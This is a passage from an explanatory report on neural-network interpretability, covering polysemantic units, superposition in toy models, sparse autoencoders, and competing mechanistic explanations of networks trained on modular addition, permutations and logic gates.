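Units can be polysemantic without superposition, which requires more features than dimensions. Suppose two features have values f and g, and two units without ReLU hold f + g and f − g. Both units respond to both features, but half their sum is exactly f and half their difference is exactly g, so the two dimensions hold two features without interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the same point with a 45-degree rotation, which makes every unit polysemantic but keeps the features at right angles and loses no information.

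The number of features in the quadrant networks is debatable. Three units are too few if the features are x positive, x negative, y positive and y negative, but more than enough if the features are the two coordinates. A researcher who finds a polysemantic unit therefore has to establish which features the network represents before concluding that it represents more features than it has units.

### What ablating one unit can miss

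One could argue that the labels don't matter because ablation will reveal what a unit does. Ablation does reveal this in the handmade four-unit network. At (2, 1), setting max(0, x) to zero leaves the upper-right and upper-left scores tied at 1. The scores still reflect the sign of y but no longer reflect the sign of x, which that unit supplied.

The same test fails in the three-unit network. At (2, −1.5), setting unit 1 to zero raises the lower-right score from 1.5 to 2, and the other two units are already at zero. Zeroing any combination of first-layer units never changes the answer for a point that this network correctly places in the lower right. A researcher might conclude that the first layer plays no part in identifying that quadrant, but the network identifies it by the layer's low activity. Raising unit 1 to 3 would reveal this dependence, because the answer would switch to upper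 right.

Redundancy can also hide a unit's role. Suppose units A and B always have the same activation, and a later unit computes max(0, A + B − 0.5). When A and B are both 1, the later unit's value is 1.5. Zeroing either A or B lowers it to 0.5, so the unit stays on. It turns off only if both are zeroed. If the network's answer depends only on whether the later unit is on, A and B each look unnecessary when tested alone. A code that resists dropout will tend to behave this way. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* cites a 2020 finding that language models can keep 97 per cent of their accuracy with only 10 per cent of their units.

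Ablating units together solves the example with A and B, but the number of combinations grows quickly. 200 units form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Joint ablation also needs careful interpretation. Bleher gradually suppressed groups of units and recorded which other units changed. He did this by moving the input, so that the network only had activations it could really produce. He had hoped that polysemantic units would stand out by belonging to many of the resulting groups.

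In the handmade three-unit network, the unit for the lower-right quadrant belonged to 14 of the largest groups, more than any other unit. The six units that mix both coordinates each belonged to between two and seven. The method checked only whether ablating units together had an effect, not whether that effect exceeded the effects of ablating them one at a time. It therefore remained unclear whether the units in a group actually worked together, even though the network had only seven hidden units and a known design.

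Large effects can be just as hard to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the most active 30 per cent of units in the language model GPT-2 for the two classes of a film-review dataset, and found an overlap of more than 60 per cent. Ablating a shared unit could damage performance on both classes, but that would not show whether the unit has two meanings or just one that both classes need, such as a role in processing any English sentence. In a more extreme case, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 language models and found that disabling as few as three units could make models with billions of parameters collapse. In three of the largest models, the damage extended to all seven benchmark tasks. When every ability fails at once, the ablation gives almost no clue to what those units compute.

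## How can a network hold more features than it has units?

The idea that features need not correspond to single units goes back to the connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled thought with networks of simple units. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a representation local when each unit stands for one thing, and distributed when each thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things.

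Hinton and colleagues expected distributed representations to give a network several useful abilities almost automatically. It could recall a whole memory from a partial or slightly wrong description, because the part of the pattern that fits would activate the rest. It would also generalize. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the weights leading out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of the same units, so the network will now predict that gorillas like onions too. Finally, a new concept would need only a new pattern, not a spare unit with the right connections, which would rarely exist. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that even one unit is connected to a particular set of six is about one in a million.

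Distributed codes can also be more precise. Suppose n units must represent a dot's position in a space of k dimensions, and each unit is on when the dot lies in its zone, meaning within distance r of the unit's centre. Hinton and colleagues show that the accuracy is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the whole code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit locates the dot less precisely, because the dot must lie where many large zones overlap. This works only if few dots are present at once, because when several dots fall in the same zones, the pattern of active units no longer shows where each one is.

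The overlap that lets a network apply facts about chimpanzees to gorillas is harmful when two things are unrelated. This harmful effect is called interference. Hinton and colleagues also warned people who think they understand a network because they set every connection by hand. If the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions, they wrote, "this understanding can often be illusory".

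### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2022, turned these ideas into a network small enough to analyse completely. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a shorter list h of m hidden activations and then tries to recover it:

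h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the weight matrix is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying h by the transposed matrix Wᵀ measures how far h points in each of these directions. The network applies ReLU only to the outputs. The loss is the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenter chooses.

Without the ReLU, the best such network keeps the m most important features at right angles to each other and ignores the rest. ReLU networks with 20 features and five hidden units did the same when the features were always active. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them by letting their directions overlap, beginning with the less important ones.

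The smallest case, with two features and one hidden unit, can be worked out by hand. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features be equally important. The network has two main options:

- It can store the first feature exactly and always guess the average, p/2, for the second. The expected loss is p/3 − p²/4.
- It can give the features opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Both are then exact unless they are active together, when each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. With no biases, the expected loss is p²/3.

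Sharing the unit is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57 per cent. At p = 0.1, sharing gives a loss of 0.003, against 0.031 for dropping a feature. At that sparsity, sharing is still better if the second feature is only 6 per cent as important as the first. At the crossover, the best weight for the second feature jumps straight from 0 to −1. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing, and reports it in trained networks as well as in the formulas.

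Larger networks arranged their features in surprisingly regular patterns. With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the number of dimensions per feature stayed near one half over a wide range as features became rarer, instead of falling smoothly. This happened because features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, with each pair sharing one dimension. Some features also formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, which give each feature 2/3, 3/4 and 2/5 of a dimension respectively. Similar shapes solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves as they repel each other. According to the paper, this regularity may be partly peculiar to the toy model.

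The pentagon shows how features interfere. Its five features, A to E, are arrows of length 1 in a plane, with 72 degrees between neighbours. An active feature with value 1 adds its arrow to h. The readout for each feature is then the sum of the cosines of the angles between its arrow and the active ones.

| Readout before the bias | Only A active | A and B active | A and C active |
|---|---|---|---|
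| A | 1 | 1.309 | 0.191 |
| B | 0.309 | 1.309 | 0.618 |
| C | −0.809 | −0.5 | 0.191 |
| D | −0.809 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| E | 0.309 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output after a bias of −0.309 and ReLU | A = 0.691 | A = 1, B = 1 | B = 0.309 |

When only A is active, its neighbours B and E each receive a false signal of 0.309. The bias removes this signal, and the ReLU removes the negative values, but the bias also reduces A's output to 0.691. Lengthening the arrows by 20 per cent and changing the bias to −0.447 restores A's output to 1, although a feature at half strength then has an output of 0.28 instead of 0.5.

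The network can handle two neighbouring features being active together, but A and C are 144 degrees apart and nearly cancel. Their readouts are only 0.191 each, while the readout for B, which is absent, is 0.618. After the bias is added, the network outputs B but not A or C. A better readout would not help, because the arrows for A and C add up to exactly 0.618 times the arrow for B, so the hidden activations are the same as if B alone were active at that strength.

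These errors are tolerable because they are rare. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on 2.3 per cent of inputs. Half of the possible pairs are neighbours in the pentagon, so the serious errors affect just over 1 per cent of inputs. A network that kept two features at right angles and dropped the other three would miss an active feature on 14 per cent of inputs. But if each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active on 81 per cent of inputs, and the pentagon would be a poor choice.

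The arrangement changes when features are unequal or related. When one of the five features was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. The network places features that tend to occur together at right angles when there is room, and features that never occur together opposite each other, where their interference is harmless.

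The pentagon network has ten weights and five biases, and it passes all four tests of understanding set out at the start of this report: a person can run it, predict its output, say what its parts do and describe it in a sentence. The parts that represent features are the five directions. The two hidden units have no particular meaning, because rotating the whole pentagon changes the weights but leaves every output the same. Even in a network this small, someone who plotted the weights or ablated one unit at a time would have trouble finding the five features.

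An attacker can also exploit interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* measured how much damage a small, deliberately chosen change to the input could do. As superposition formed, networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

### From storing features to computing with them

The pentagon network only stores its inputs and gives them back. A network that does useful work has to compute new features from old ones, and it is less obvious that a network can do this with fewer units than features.

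*Toy Models of Superposition* studied networks that compute absolute values. Computing one exactly takes two ReLU units per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 units can handle 20 features exactly. The researchers trained networks with 40 hidden units to compute the absolute values of 100 features of declining importance. The network still usefully approximated the answer even when the features were so rare that every unit handled many of them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) found this model unsatisfactory because it involved almost no computation.

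Hänni and colleagues study the task of computing the AND of every pair among m features that are each either 0 or 1. The straightforward solution uses one unit per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both features are on, and so needs 4,950 units for 100 features. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each unit to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it switches on when at least two features in its subset are on. To check whether features a and b are both on, they average all the units whose subsets contain both.

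Suppose eight units have both a and b in their subsets. If a and b are the only active features, all eight units have an activation of 1, and so does their average. If a and c are on instead, only the units whose subsets also contain c respond. If there is one such unit, the average is 1/8, a small false signal. Larger networks can make this interference arbitrarily small, provided that few features are on at once. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of units needed grows only as m^(2/3), even if the inputs arrive in superposition, while the number of pairs grows as m². The errors would accumulate over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers in between that clean up the signal.

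They also proved that a wide enough layer with purely random weights very probably does the same. Someone could then read the AND of two features from the activations of a network that never learned to compute it and does not use it. Finding a feature in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a limit on this compression by counting. Suppose a layer must be able to put m features into any chosen order, depending on its weights. There are m! possible orders, and each needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits. For 1,000 features that is about 8,530 bits, so a square layer with 8-bit weights needs at least 33 units. In general, n units can compute at most about n²/log n features, whereas the number of features they can store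 grows exponentially with n. The pairwise construction does not break this limit, because it computes one fixed set of pairs and separate readout weights select the wanted ones.

The proofs show what weights could do, but not whether training finds such weights. The first clear candidate for a trained network that had found them turned out to be doing something else. Braun and colleagues presented it in 2025. It had 50 ReLU units and seemed to compute ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs, a task they called compressed computation. Its loss was lower than a network could reach by computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest.

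Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side path that carried the inputs past the 50 units to the output. The path encoded the 100 inputs as random directions that were not quite at right angles, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. In effect, the units had to produce

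y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M holds the corrections for these leaks. The network could lower its loss by learning the corrections, without computing any additional ReLU functions. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network that had trained with the leaks went straight back to the level of 50 functions when they continued its training without them. They could not fully explain what the original network did, although it had a single hidden layer and they could read every weight.

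One of them, Stefan Heimersheim, then found a version that does seem to work, described in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026). They removed the side path and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. To see why this helps, suppose a network can either compute one feature perfectly and ignore another, with errors of 0 and 1, or compute both partly, with errors of 0.8 each. Under squared loss the totals are 1 and 1.28, so ignoring one feature is better. With fourth powers they are 1 and 0.82, so sharing the error is better. The network trained this way handled all 100 features about equally well. Ignoring half of them would have given a loss about 28 times as high.

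In this network, each input had strong positive weights, of about 0.34, to between five and seven of the 50 units, and weights close to zero to the others. These strongly connected units acted as the input's codeword. Each unit belonged to 10 to 12 codewords, so every unit was highly polysemantic. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations caused by one input onto the codeword of another, the network's strongest output was always the one that belonged to the new codeword. The output weights nearly inverted the input weights.

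A list of codewords and three numbers can therefore replace all 10,000 weights. The numbers are one value for the strong input weights, one for the weak ones and a scale for the output. A network built this way had a loss 13 per cent higher than the original's. Another, with codewords the researchers designed themselves, came within 12 per cent of the original's loss. This is the kind of shorter procedure that most small networks lack, but it is not quite complete, because the strong weights vary in ways that affect the loss. Units that appear in more codewords have smaller strong weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. The rest has no full explanation.

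Training can produce computation in superposition, at least for a very simple function. But this required an unusual loss, and the network went back to computing 50 functions when trained on the same task with squared error, so it is harder to say how common such computation is elsewhere. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of the techniques from their proofs in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

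### Finding the features without being told

The experimenter chose the features in each of these networks, so the readouts in the pentagon table have labels, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could look up which units each input used. *Toy Models of Superposition* states that its networks can be studied because the features are known. A researcher given only the hidden activations of an unfamiliar network would not know which directions are features, or even how many features to look for.

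Sparse autoencoders are the most common attempt to solve this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that learns to reproduce the activations a of the first:

z = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

a′ = W₂z + b₂

It has many more hidden units than a has dimensions, and training allows only a few of them to be active at a time. The usual loss is

‖a − a′‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term rewards accurate reproduction, and the second penalises activity. Each column of W₂ is a candidate feature direction. Researchers hope that the loss is lowest when the second network rebuilds the activations from a few of the directions that the first network uses.

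The pentagon shows how this hope can fail. When A and C are both active, an autoencoder with the right five directions could reproduce the hidden activations exactly by using either A and C, at a total activity of 2, or B alone, at 0.618. The penalty is lower for B, the wrong answer, so if A and C often occurred together, the autoencoder would regularly indicate a feature that was absent.

Researchers can use toy data to check how often autoencoders go wrong, because they generate the activations themselves from known directions. In 2022, Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* described an early test in which a simple sparse autoencoder recovered the known features of a toy dataset.

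In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests typically had only about two features per dimension, far fewer than researchers assume in real networks. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four recent types of autoencoder. Each had 3,200 hidden units and the correct target for how many should be active, which nobody would know for a real network.

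When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, closely matched three of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of units active on every input, recovered 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. A researcher who judged the autoencoders by how well they reproduced the activations would have rated them about equally.

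Features are easier to recover when each sample combines fewer of them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports a training method that recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions. The crowding was the same, at 32 features per dimension, but each sample combined only three features instead of about 20. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from theory and toy data that autoencoders generally fail to recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse. TopK's success with 20 active features suggests that the training method also matters.

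Independent features are also likely to be easier to recover than real ones. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a test with 16,384 features, many of them arranged in hierarchies, in 768 dimensions. For example, a feature for golden retrievers might be active only when the feature for dogs is. None of the five types of autoencoder they tried was perfect. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best but reproduced the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reproduced the activations well by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

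Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because its activations are guaranteed to be sums of a few feature directions, as autoencoders assume. An autoencoder that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a large language model. Even one that succeeds may fail on a real network if some of the network's features are not sparse or are not directions, and Hänni and colleagues consider both possible.

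## Which small networks have been explained, and do the explanations agree?

In a few small networks, researchers found the features without a sparse autoencoder by using the mathematics of the task to decide where to look. The best-known case is modular addition, which means adding whole numbers and starting again from zero at some number p. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

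### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, turn each input symbol into a list of numbers called an embedding and use attention to combine information from different symbols. This one had a single attention layer followed by 512 ReLU units. It had about 227,000 parameters, 17 times as many as the digit classifier.

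The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers on a circle. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. Adding two angles then adds the numbers, and any full turn drops out, just as modular addition requires. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with the identity

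cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

and its counterpart for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is a sum over several frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With p = 7 and k = 1, the numbers 3 and 5 become angles of 154.3 and 257.1 degrees. These angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1.

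| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | With k = 1 and 2 | With k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.623 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.223 | −1.123 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.901 | −0.277 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but the margin is small when p is large. For p = 113, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the runner-up about 2.6.

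The first evidence for this account comes from the weights. The embeddings of 113 numbers could vary at 56 frequencies, but they varied noticeably at only six, and the later layers made significant use of only five. Ten directions in the space of the 512 activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, captured nearly all of the weights that turn activations into scores. The cosines and sines of a + b in the formula explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations along those directions. For 433 of the 512 individual units, a simple combination of sines and cosines at a single frequency described the activation well.

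The ablation results were consistent with the weights. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores sharply increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of the 433 units with the formulas that described them, the loss rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change.

The account also explained grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. The circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on new pairs jumped. That jump came while weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

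Anyone who can add modulo 113 can predict the network's answers, so predicting its scores is a better test of the explanation. The network produces 113 scores for each pair of inputs, or 1.4 million in all, and a formula with five frequencies and five coefficients explains 95 per cent of their variance. We can also say what most of the units do, and state a procedure far shorter than the list of weights. Judged by the four abilities, this explanation is much better than any we have for the smaller digit classifier, largely because trigonometry already described addition on a circle.

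The same approach has worked on some related networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, and confirms by changing the weights that accuracy depends on the frequencies. Other modular operations are harder to analyse exactly. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that not all of them have a known formula to look for, and finds that networks trained on multiplication often show a different pattern, with weights that lean towards either cosines or sines.

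### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, so it added the embeddings of the two numbers. Both learned the task and arranged their embeddings in circles. The network with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which the paper calls the clock. The network with constant attention used a method that nobody had described before, called the pizza.

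The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. Seen from the centre, the midpoint lies halfway between the two angles, or exactly opposite. Doubling its angle therefore gives the sum of the two angles in either case. To double an angle, the network relies on the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

which needs only absolute values, and ReLU units can compute those exactly. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes easy. Without attention, the pizza is the more natural method.

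The midpoint has a weakness. When two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, it falls close to the centre, and its direction is hard to read. The pizza's scores therefore contain an extra factor:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Four pairs of numbers add up to 1 modulo 7. With k = 1, the clock algorithm treats all four pairs alike, but the pizza algorithm does not.

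| Pair | Clock: score of the right answer | Pizza: score of the right answer | Pizza: lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.377 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.901 | 0.339 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.623 | 0.235 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.223 | 0.084 |

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. In the pizza network, which has constant attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b. In the clock network it did not. When they kept only one circle of embeddings at a time, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 33 per cent overall and to zero for certain values of a − b. With three circles it recovered to 91 per cent, because pairs that lie opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. The clock network was right every time with three circles.

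A further test used gradients, which measure how a small change to each embedding affects a score. The pizza algorithm depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the same small change to either has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The effects were 99 per cent similar in the pizza network and 33 per cent similar in the clock network.

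A researcher who looked only at the embeddings would have seen circles in both networks and concluded that both were clocks. The scores could also have misled them, because the clock formula explained 75 per cent of the variance in the scores for single circles of the pizza network, compared with 99 per cent for the pizza formula. So a wrong explanation can do about as well as a typical circuit in a larger network, although the measures are not quite the same.

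Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with attention of intermediate strength. Networks with weaker attention used the pizza method and those with stronger attention used the clock, with a fairly abrupt switch between them. The switch came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Some networks may have used the pizza method on some circles and the clock on others.

Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict measure, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

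The number of frequencies varies as well. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that simple networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for p = 113, while transformers used far fewer. The paper looks for one abstract algorithm behind all these solutions. Such an algorithm could well exist, but it would have to omit details that matter for particular networks, such as which pairs of numbers are difficult for a network.

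### Three explanations for shuffling five objects

Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations. Performing two permutations in a row has the same effect as some single permutation, which a network can learn to identify. This task resembles modular addition, except that the order of the two inputs matters. Both systems are groups, meaning collections of reversible operations that can be combined.

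Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve every task of this kind with matrices. A group has sets of matrices, called representations, in which multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for a followed by b, or ab for short. In their account the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

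where ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is right, the three matrices cancel to leave the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the clock is a special case.

Their main network relied mostly on a representation by 4 × 4 matrices. The trace is then the number of objects that c puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, while the closest wrong answers, which put three objects in the right place, score 2.

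Of the network's 128 hidden units, 119 belonged to this representation. Another seven tracked each permutation's parity, which is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. The last two were dead, meaning they were off for all 14,400 possible inputs.

The traces of the two representations explained 85 per cent of the variance in the scores. The part of the activations corresponding to the main product matrix ρ(a)ρ(b) explained only 11 per cent of the variance of those 119 units, but removing it destroyed the network's performance.

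Chughtai and colleagues repeated their analysis on seven groups and two architectures. They found the matrix method in every case, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different representations, and different numbers of them. They concluded that studying one network is not enough to predict what others will do, even on the same task.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They found no matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of even and odd permutations. In their account, each hidden unit helps determine whether the combined permutation has a certain property, such as moving object 1 to place 5. The permutations that share such a property form a coset.

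A unit can test whether object 1 ends up in place 5 by comparing numbers. The first permutation moves object 1 to some middle place, and object 1 reaches place 5 only if the second permutation moves whatever is in that middle place there. Suppose the first permutation sends the unit 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the middle place is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second sends the negative of the number for the place whose object it moves to place 5. If the two places match, the total is zero. If the first permutation moves object 1 to place 2 but the second moves the object in place 4 to place 5, the total is 2 + 2 = 4. The unit switches on, which means object 1 does not end up in place 5.

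Negative totals also mean no, but ReLU turns them into zero, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. If this explanation is right, the network should work even better with the absolute value in place of ReLU, because it would no longer lose the negative totals. When Stander and colleagues made this change in every unit, without retraining, accuracy was perfect and the loss fell. They also reversed the signs of the numbers from one permutation, which reduced accuracy to zero, and then from both, which did no harm. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the units that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged.

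The two accounts make similar predictions about the scores because the trace and a tally of yes/no answers about places both count how many objects c puts in the right place. The scores alone could not have settled the dispute, so Stander and colleagues used the weights as evidence. The outgoing weights of units that computed the answer to the same question had an average correlation of 81 per cent. The correlation was about zero for units that computed answers to different questions of the same type, even though these units often belonged to the same representation.

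Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both accounts were correct about individual units but incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU units could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not explained which numbers the units compare, and many choices of numbers that cancel in the right cases would still produce a network that performs poorly.

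The missing piece was a set of five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, one for each object. Multiplying an arrow by the 4 × 4 matrix of a permutation turns it into another of the five, so the matrices shuffle the arrows exactly as the permutations shuffle the objects. For each pair of arrows r and s, the network has a unit with the activation

max(0, r · ρ(x)v − v · ρ(y)s)

where x and y are the two input permutations and v is a direction that all 25 units share. The two terms cancel when the combined permutation turns s into r. The numbers that Stander and colleagues had found are the positions of the five arrows along v.

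This account explains why networks learned one of the group's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. Wu and colleagues show that the more common one needs five arrows and so 25 units, while the other needs at least ten arrows and 100 units.

Ablations and similar interventions had not shown which account was correct. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and got similar results. They then applied a harder test by checking whether a computer could use each account to prove a network's accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input. The arrow account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of 100 networks, while the coset account gave no useful guarantee for any of them. A failed proof is only weak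 evidence against an explanation, since a better proof might exist.

For most of the rest, the new account gave no guarantee. Closer inspection showed that many of these networks did not work as the account described. In some, the units did not share one direction v, and in others, some pairs of arrows had no unit. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing units approximate the full sum with fewer units, as other researchers had found in modular addition. They claim to understand only about half of their networks, even though all 100 had the same architecture and learned the same task.

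### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

The three accounts of the permutation networks were partly compatible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for incompatible explanations. They chose networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation and apply the usual tests to each.

The first example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several procedures give this result. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

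One common strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in those circuits as a logic gate. On average, a circuit had 536 readings in which all the gates fitted together, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

A single unit shows where the ambiguity comes from. Suppose its activation is max(0, x + y), so that it is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we raise that threshold to 1.5. The rest of the network may rule out one of these readings, but if the network contains two such units, we could read either one as the OR and the other as the AND.

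The other strategy starts with a procedure and looks for it in the network. Researchers replace a unit's activation with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as it should under the procedure. Méloux and colleagues tried only two procedures for XOR, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two units wide to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit reading. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

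These counts probably overstate the disagreement. If a network computes XOR along two redundant paths, each path passes the circuit test on its own, but the full explanation is that the network has both. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so the tests can rule out few explanations. When the team trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

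Méloux and colleagues consider either accepting many explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it, or ranking them with stricter tests. They doubt that simplicity would be enough to rank them, because a difference of one unit is a poor reason to choose between entirely different procedures. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and justify any omissions.

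Requiring a proof for the permutation networks exposed gaps that interventions had missed, which suggests that stricter tests can help. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends interventions for which rival explanations predict different results. The clock and the pizza meet this standard because only the pizza predicts errors that depend on a − b. But a researcher has to think of the rival explanation first, and nobody had thought of the pizza when Nanda and colleagues published the clock.

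### Testing whether two networks work the same way

Two methods proposed in 2026 are meant to compare networks without explaining them first. If such comparisons are reliable, researchers could explain a small network and apply that explanation to any larger one that works the same way.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether a network's hidden activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always are, and 1 if the activations don't distinguish the two networks.

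Sun and Toneva tested this on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

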